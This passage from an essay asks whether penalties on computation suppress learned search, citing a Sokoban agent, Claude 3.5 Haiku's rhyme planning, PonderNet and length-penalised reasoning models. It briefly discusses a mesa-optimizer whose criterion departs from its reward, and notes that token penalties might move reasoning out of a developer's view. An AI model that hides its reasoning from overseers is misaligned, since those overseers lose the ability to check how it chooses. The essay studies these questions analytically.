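2. The network's connections extend these marks a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
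3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative marks. These spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger marks wins.

In one level, two equally long routes were both active at first, and then the slightly stronger one switched off the other. When the researchers removed the connections that caused this, both stayed active. This is search in the narrow sense, at least for choosing between routes for a single box. The network compares the routes simply by picking the one with the stronger marks, without calculating a separate score for each.

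The 2025 paper presents the agent as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, with a learned criterion that differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points per step, but the marks don't get weaker on longer routes. The network usually picks the shorter route only because the marks along it meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The difference between criterion and reward is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a penalty can change what a network does without becoming part of the criterion it uses to compare plans.

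Extending a route by one square uses the same operation everywhere on the board, so the network can store that operation once and apply it to all squares in parallel. Considering another route also adds no FLOPs. In the extended model of search, this makes $c$ small, and the variety of levels makes $N$ large, so the model would also predict search here.

This agent is recurrent, and Vendrov had accepted that recurrence would favour search. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent, and Leela's network isn't recurrent either. Reusing parameters may make search easier to learn, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

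### Planning ahead in a language model

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the model wrote the first word of the line, its activity represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

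The model therefore had a target several tokens ahead and more than one candidate for it. This is planning in the sense that the model chose a later word first and wrote towards it. It would be search if the model also worked out how good a line each word would give, but the rhyme experiment doesn't establish that. The model may have learned a heuristic for picking the end word from the many finished couplets in human writing.

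### Paying for extra steps

Under a fixed budget, a network has no reason to save computation. Alex Graves, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, designed a way to add one. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), a recurrent network can update its internal state several times for each input before it moves on. With no limit, it tends to continue for as long as possible, since this postpones predictions that might be wrong. Graves therefore added a charge to the prediction error $L$ that training minimises:

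$$L + \tau \sum_t \left(N_t + R_t\right)$$

$N_t$ is the number of updates for input $t$, $R_t$ is a remainder between 0 and 1 that lets gradient descent adjust the stopping point, and $\tau$ is the penalty for each update. If $\tau$ is 0.01, another update is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than 0.01. $\tau$ is a marginal cost, like the bird's opportunity cost.

*PonderNet* (2021) points out two weaknesses in this method. The result depends heavily on the choice of $\tau$, and the gradient of the computation penalty passes only through the last step, which biases the training signal about how much computation to use. PonderNet instead learns a probability of stopping at each step, and training penalises stopping times that depart too far from a chosen pattern. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) adds a small controller that decides after each adjustment of a model's hidden state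 whether to make another. It stops when the controller is confident enough or the compute budget runs out.

These methods control how long a network computes, but they don't show what it does in that time. An extra update could examine another candidate or just refine a single estimate. PonderNet's remark that pressure to compute efficiently acts as a form of Occam's razor is too loose to settle the question, since a short computation isn't necessarily a short program.

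The Sokoban agent is a more informative case because researchers can see its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the agent sometimes starts a level by walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points but gives the network another nine layers of computation. They found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels. When they had the agent compute for six steps before moving, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. Plans also improved faster during cycles than at matched moments outside them.

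An agent loses 0.6 points by taking six extra steps and earns 10 by finishing a level, so these detours are worthwhile if they raise its chance of finishing by at least six percentage points. The threshold is lower if we count the penalties that an agent keeps collecting in a level it can't finish.

The researchers then trained new agents that could also stand still, at a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points per step, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. Agents with the 0.05 penalty stood still more often but walked in circles less, and the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same or fell slightly. This suggests that the penalty did not determine how much the agents thought. The share of levels solved varied between about 60% and 70%.

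Halving the penalty on thinking time changed how the agent got that time but hardly changed the total. The agent may already have been thinking for as long as was useful, in which case only a much higher penalty would reduce its planning. The experiment tested a narrow range of penalties and counted steps rather than the routes the network compared.

In 2024, Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar built a recurrent network that could choose between thinking and acting. Their agent had to find a hidden reward in a maze and then return to it from new starting places as often as it could in a limited time. At each point it could move, or pause and imagine a path it would be likely to take. A move took 400 milliseconds of simulated time and an imagined path took 120. The only drawback of pausing was that it left less time to collect rewards. The network learned to pause when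 imagining a path was most useful, and people doing the same task also took longer to think in situations where the network paused more.

This resembles search, because the agent can imagine one path, find that it misses the reward, and imagine another. But the network was given the ability to imagine paths and only had to learn when to use it. The result supports the view that a penalty on computation makes search selective once a system can search. It provides little evidence about whether a network would develop search under such a penalty, a question the human experiments also left open.

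### Paying for tokens

In language models, the penalized steps are tokens of written reasoning. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described one such penalty in its 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Training compares the lengths of several answers to each question. The shortest gets a length score of 0.5, the longest gets −0.5, and the rest fall in between. If the answers run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gains 0.25 and a correct answer of 4,000 loses 0.25. Wrong answers can lose points for length but can't gain any for being short.

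Moonshot found that this penalty could slow learning at the start, so it first trained the model without the penalty and added it later. This fits the prediction that a penalty on computation does more harm to a system that is still learning to reason than to one that already can. But it is weak evidence about search, because learning could slow for other reasons. For example, a model that gets few answers right early on might simply learn to write less.

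Another 2025 method, by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, adds a desired length to the question and deducts 0.0003 points for every token by which the answer misses it. A correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens therefore earns 0.7 points instead of 1. The trained model followed the requested lengths fairly closely, and it was more accurate when allowed to write more. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, also in 2025, rewarded models for shorter correct answers, which cut computation substantially while keeping most of the accuracy.

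A small loss of accuracy when reasoning is shortened could mean that much of the original reasoning was unnecessary. It could also mean that the model still does the same reasoning in fewer words, or now does some of it inside its forward passes. Counting tokens can't distinguish these possibilities. Counting how often a model writes that it will try something else would also be unreliable, because a model can switch approaches without saying so.

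An earlier experiment shows that some reasoning can move into the forward pass. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a small language model, GPT-2 Small, to multiply numbers by writing out the intermediate steps. They then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued, until the model had to write the answer directly. It reached up to 99% accuracy when multiplying two nine-digit numbers. Models trained without the written steps failed on numbers longer than four digits.

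The network's fixed amount of computation was therefore always enough for the multiplication, but gradient descent didn't find the solution without the intermediate stage. Multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so the experiment leaves open whether comparing several plans could also move from written reasoning into the network's internal computation. If it could, a token penalty might hide search instead of removing it, and a developer who reads the model's reasoning would see less of how it chooses.

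### Penalties on activity and wiring

Some researchers have imitated the brain's energy limits more directly. In 2022, Abdullahi Ali and colleagues showed recurrent networks images of handwritten digits in a predictable order and trained them only to keep their own activity low. The networks learned to predict the next image and cancel the expected part of the input, which reduced their activity. Some units came to represent the predictions and others the remaining errors. Neuroscientists call this arrangement predictive coding, and some think the brain works in a similar way.

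In a 2023 study, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues instead penalised wiring. They placed the units of recurrent networks in a three-dimensional box, penalised long connections more than short ones, and favoured connections that helped signals travel through the whole network. The networks learned to remember a goal and then choose the move that led towards it. Under these penalties, they developed clusters of closely connected units with a few links between clusters, much like brains, and a more energy-efficient code than networks without the spatial constraint.

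In both studies, penalties changed how networks represent and move information. Neither study tested for search, and neither task required much of it. Ali's networks chose no actions, and Achterberg's picked between two moves after seeing the goal. Penalties on activity could still affect search. A network like the Sokoban agent marks many routes at once, and an activity penalty would apply to each marked square. Under that penalty, it might examine fewer routes at a time, as energy limits may have encouraged the brain to do.

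### Does price reduce search, and does diversity increase it?

The model of search predicts that a higher penalty on computation reduces search and that more varied tasks increase it. The experiments test the first prediction much better than the second, but even their tests of the first are incomplete.

| Experiments | Cost | What happened to search | Fit with the predicted effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
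| Leela's policy (Jenner, Cruz, Lin and their colleagues) | Fixed budget | Look-ahead, with signs of comparison between moves | No test, because the budget didn't vary |
| Chess transformers (Ruoss and colleagues) | Fixed budget, with search during training | Learned evaluations replaced most of the engine's search, at a loss of 412 rating points | Consistent, but the researchers imposed the replacement |
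| Sokoban agent (Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues) | Fixed budget | Parallel search for routes | Contradicts only the claim that limits always eliminate search |
| Sokoban agent with cheaper pauses | Penalty per step | Total thinking steps hardly changed | Weak evidence against a strong effect |
| Graves's method and PonderNet | Penalty on extra updates | Not measured | Price limits computation, effect on search unknown |
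| Maze agent (Jensen and colleagues) | Lost time | More planning where it helped most | Consistent for an agent that can already plan |
| Language models with length penalties | Penalty per token | Shorter reasoning, but search not measured | Consistent only if less text means less search |
| Activity and wiring penalties | Penalty on energy or distance | Not measured | No test |

When the compute budget is fixed, the effect on search depends mainly on how much of the budget each further candidate uses. The Sokoban agent can represent another route without using any more FLOPs, which may be why search survives in a network with nine layers per move. Vendrov's argument applies best when each candidate needs a lot of separate computation, as when a chess engine evaluates thousands of positions, and poorly when candidates share almost all of their computation. Cutting a network's FLOPs would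 therefore not necessarily eliminate search, and might only make it more parallel.

The evidence that task diversity leads to search is circumstantial. Chess and Sokoban both present far more situations than a network could memorise, and networks trained on each learned to plan. But these studies didn't compare how much the same network searched when trained on narrower and wider sets of tasks. Search may have appeared because the tasks varied, or because an early mistake in either game can have consequences many moves later, which makes planning useful even in a single level.

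Changes during training provide a further hint. Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban agent every million steps and found that its internal plans and its ability to benefit from extra thinking time developed together during the first 50 million. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that this benefit later declined slowly on medium-difficulty levels but not on hard ones. They suggest that the network had learned when to think. Alternatively, it may have learned good responses to common patterns and needed less search for them, as people do with practice.

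The Sokoban agent would suit a direct test of both predictions. Researchers could train copies of it on 10, 1,000 or 900,000 levels, each with several different penalties per step, and count the routes that each network marks before it settles on one. The model of search predicts the most routes for the copy with the greatest variety of levels and the lowest penalty. If a higher penalty reduced the pacing but not the number of routes, that would show that the penalty had limited thinking time without changing the algorithm.
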